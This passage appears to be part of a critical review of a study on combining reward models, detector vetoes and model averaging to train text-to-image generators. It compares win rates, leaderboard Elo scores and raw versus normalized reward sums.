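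|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| Constraints on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| Detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.419 | 0.473 | 0.411 |
| Detectors as a veto | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Veto on every prompt | 0.559 | 0.570 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Veto only where it applies | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of two versions from one run | 0.644 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 0.568 |
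| Average of models from two recipes | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

The veto beat the added reward by 9 to 17 points, the largest and most consistent difference in the table. Ban and colleagues argue that an added term gives the model a new target to exploit. Normalization may be another cause. If a fraction $p$ of images fail a pass-or-fail test, the z-scores for passing and failing differ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. When 5% of images fail, the difference is 4.6 standard deviations, so a single failure can outweigh all the other rewards in the sum. A veto can remove only the image's positive preference score.

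Most of the veto's advantage comes from avoiding this harm. Under Gemini with the Arena scorer, the model with no detectors had a win rate of 0.642, slightly above the 0.635 of the model with vetoes. But the detectors changed what the model was good at. Clean text rendering accounted for 9% of wins with the detectors and 3% without them, and faithfulness for 16% and 9%.

As written, the formula also makes the veto ineffective for some flagged images, because it treats a preference score as positive if it exceeds the mean of the whole batch, not the mean for its prompt. Suppose three images for an easy prompt have preference z-scores of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9. If a detector flags the highest, its score falls to 0 and it drops to last place. For a hard prompt with z-scores of −0.3, −0.6 and −0.9, the highest image keeps its score and its lead even if it is flagged. Subtracting each prompt's mean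 before applying the veto would fix this.

The best model averages the parameter changes from the run without detectors and the run with them, much as "Rewarded soups" merges models trained on different rewards. Of the 1,000 prompts, the model trained without detectors clearly lost to the original model on 204, the model trained with them on 234, and both on 92. If the losses were independent, they would overlap on about 48 prompts, so the two models fail on the same prompts more often than chance but still have many separate weaknesses. The averaged model had a win rate of 0.560 on the prompts that only the model without detectors had lost and 0.397 on those that only the model with detectors had lost. Some of that recovery is luck, because these prompts were selected for an earlier loss and any new image has a chance of doing better.

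Averaging models from different recipes beat averaging two versions from the same run in all four columns. With the Arena scorer, the two averages also used slightly different merging formulas. With PickScore, both used the same formula and the advantage was larger (5 to 6 points), so the difference in formula doesn't explain the gain.

### Votes on the public leaderboard

The leaderboard converts votes into Elo scores. On the usual scale, a lead of $D$ points means an expected share of the votes equal to

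$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

The copy of the original FLUX.2-dev that Ban and colleagues entered scored 1132.8 ± 14, the model with gated constraints 1190.3, and the averaged model 1202 ± 13. The averaged model's 69-point lead over the original corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons, which is between its win rates of 57% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 66% with Gemini. Its 12-point lead over the model with gated constraints corresponds to winning only about 52%.

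The Ideogram-4 training again used an equally weighted sum, this time of rewards for preference, faithfulness, gated constraints and correct text. The text reward was added because training had damaged the model's lettering. The original model beat the two-reward model in two of the four combinations of judge and scorer, while adding gated constraints gave win rates between 0.525 and 0.623. On the leaderboard, the score rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13, equivalent to winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

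Ideogram's intervals, 1200 to 1208 and 1211 to 1237, do not quite overlap. If they are independent 95% intervals, the gain is between about 6 and 33 points, so it is probably real but could be very small.

Differences in how a model is served make the Ideogram comparison less certain. Ban and colleagues used the same settings for all their FLUX.2-dev entries, but they compared the trained Ideogram model with the public entry. In June 2026, Arena (2026) listed a Black Forest Labs model that was probably FLUX.2-dev at 1150 ± 5, about 17 points above the study's baseline copy. If it was the same model, differences in serving, date or sampling can shift a score by nearly as much as Ideogram's gain. Measured against the public entry, FLUX.2-dev would have gained 52 points instead of 69.

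The trained Ideogram model scored higher than every open model on the leaderboard in September 2026. The best closed models have since moved much further ahead. In late November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology news site, listed the leading image generator at 1430 and the eleventh at 1296. Scores of 1202 and 1224 would fall between 23rd and 24th place.

Visitors give one overall preference, so the votes don't show how much of the gain came from faithfulness and how much from aesthetics. Faithfulness and overall preference can differ considerably. *Arena-T2I Hard* measured faithfulness for 11 commercial models on 310 long, detailed prompts. Recraft V4 came fourth but ranked 29th on the leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth but ranked 15th. The Arena scorer was also trained on votes from the website where the models were tested, so the gain could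 be smaller with different voters.

### Normalization against a raw sum

Ban and colleagues state in their abstract that a naive weighted average leads to worse training, but none of their experiments compares a raw sum with a normalized one. The main ablations vary the gates, the veto and the model averaging, and the appendix adds tests of prompt filtering and performance on outside prompts. Ban and colleagues also did not try unequal weights, so their results show that weights of 1 worked for two generators and two preference scorers, but not that these weights were the best choice.

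DiffusionNFT's staged recipe is the closest in the study to a conventional weighted sum. With Gemini as the judge, it lost to the original FLUX.2-dev 71% of the time. The recipe uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with GenEval and a text-reading reward in some stages. Its poor result could come from those rewards, the stages or the different prompts as easily as from the way it adds scores.

*Arena-T2I Hard* includes the missing test, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Three runs trained for 1,000 steps with PickScore and the faithfulness checklist weighted equally. They differed only in how they combined the rewards. The first added the raw scores, the second normalized each score within the prompt's group before adding, and the third normalized each checklist question separately before adding all the results. A language model compared the trained models on 1,000 prompts.

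| Comparison | Overall | Aesthetics | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized scores against raw sum | 51.3% to 48.7% | 51.4% to 48.6% | 42.8% to 57.2% |
| Normalized scores against normalized questions | 52.8% to 47.2% | 52.7% to 47.3% | 42.8% to 57.2% |
| Raw sum against normalized questions | 53.9% to 46.1% | 53.9% to 46.1% | 52.6% to 47.4% |

Normalization was barely distinguishable from a tie overall but clearly lost on faithfulness. The margin of error with 1,000 prompts is about 2.5 points. The faithfulness figures are rougher than the others because a program inferred them from the judge's written reasoning and could not classify 30% to 40% of the judgments. Even so, they contradict the abstract, which describes the normalized recipe as a strictly better trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics than a naive weighted sum.

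The effective weights probably explain the result. They may also explain the equal-coefficient run in the MARBLE experiments, which shifted in the same direction. A checklist score can easily vary by a tenth within a group. PickScore varies by thousandths without its factor $T$, and by a few hundredths if the software divides the version with $T$ by 26. The checklist score varies more on either scale, so the raw sum would favour faithfulness. The raw sum was the better choice here for a developer who cares most about faithfulness.

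A larger effective weight did not always make the model more faithful to the prompt. Normalizing the checklist's 18 questions separately and then adding the scores gives the total a spread of about 4.2 if the answers are uncorrelated and up to 18 if they always agree, compared with 1 for PickScore. Yet the model trained with this normalization was slightly less faithful than the one trained on the raw sum. Normalizing each question also gives a rare failure on a minor detail a large z-score, which may have directed training toward such details.

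Combining the two kinds of reward had a clearer benefit than normalizing them. On FLUX.1-dev, training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both rewards with separate normalization raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Similarly, for Janus-Pro, a detector and HPSv2 together did better than either alone.

Human votes also suggest that the choice of rewards is the more important factor. *Arena-T2I Hard* collected 1,899 votes comparing images from its normalized two-reward model with images from six others, all based on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

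| Compared with | Votes | Two-reward model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward only | 223 | 95.5% |
| Weighted sum of four preference scorers | 242 | 70.2% |
| Repeated fine-tuning on selected images | 211 | 64.9% |
| HPSv3 only | 189 | 63.0% |
| PickScore only | 274 | 56.2% |
| Original model | 760 | 55.9% |

The model trained on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with weights that balanced their scales, still lost to the original model in 62% of comparisons judged by Gemini. Balancing the scales could not make up for what the four scorers measured poorly, and the model's images satisfied slightly fewer of the detailed requirements than the original's (32.2% against 32.8%). The two-reward model satisfied 40.5%, but it beat the original only modestly in the human votes, and none of the votes compared normalized rewards with a raw sum of the same rewards.
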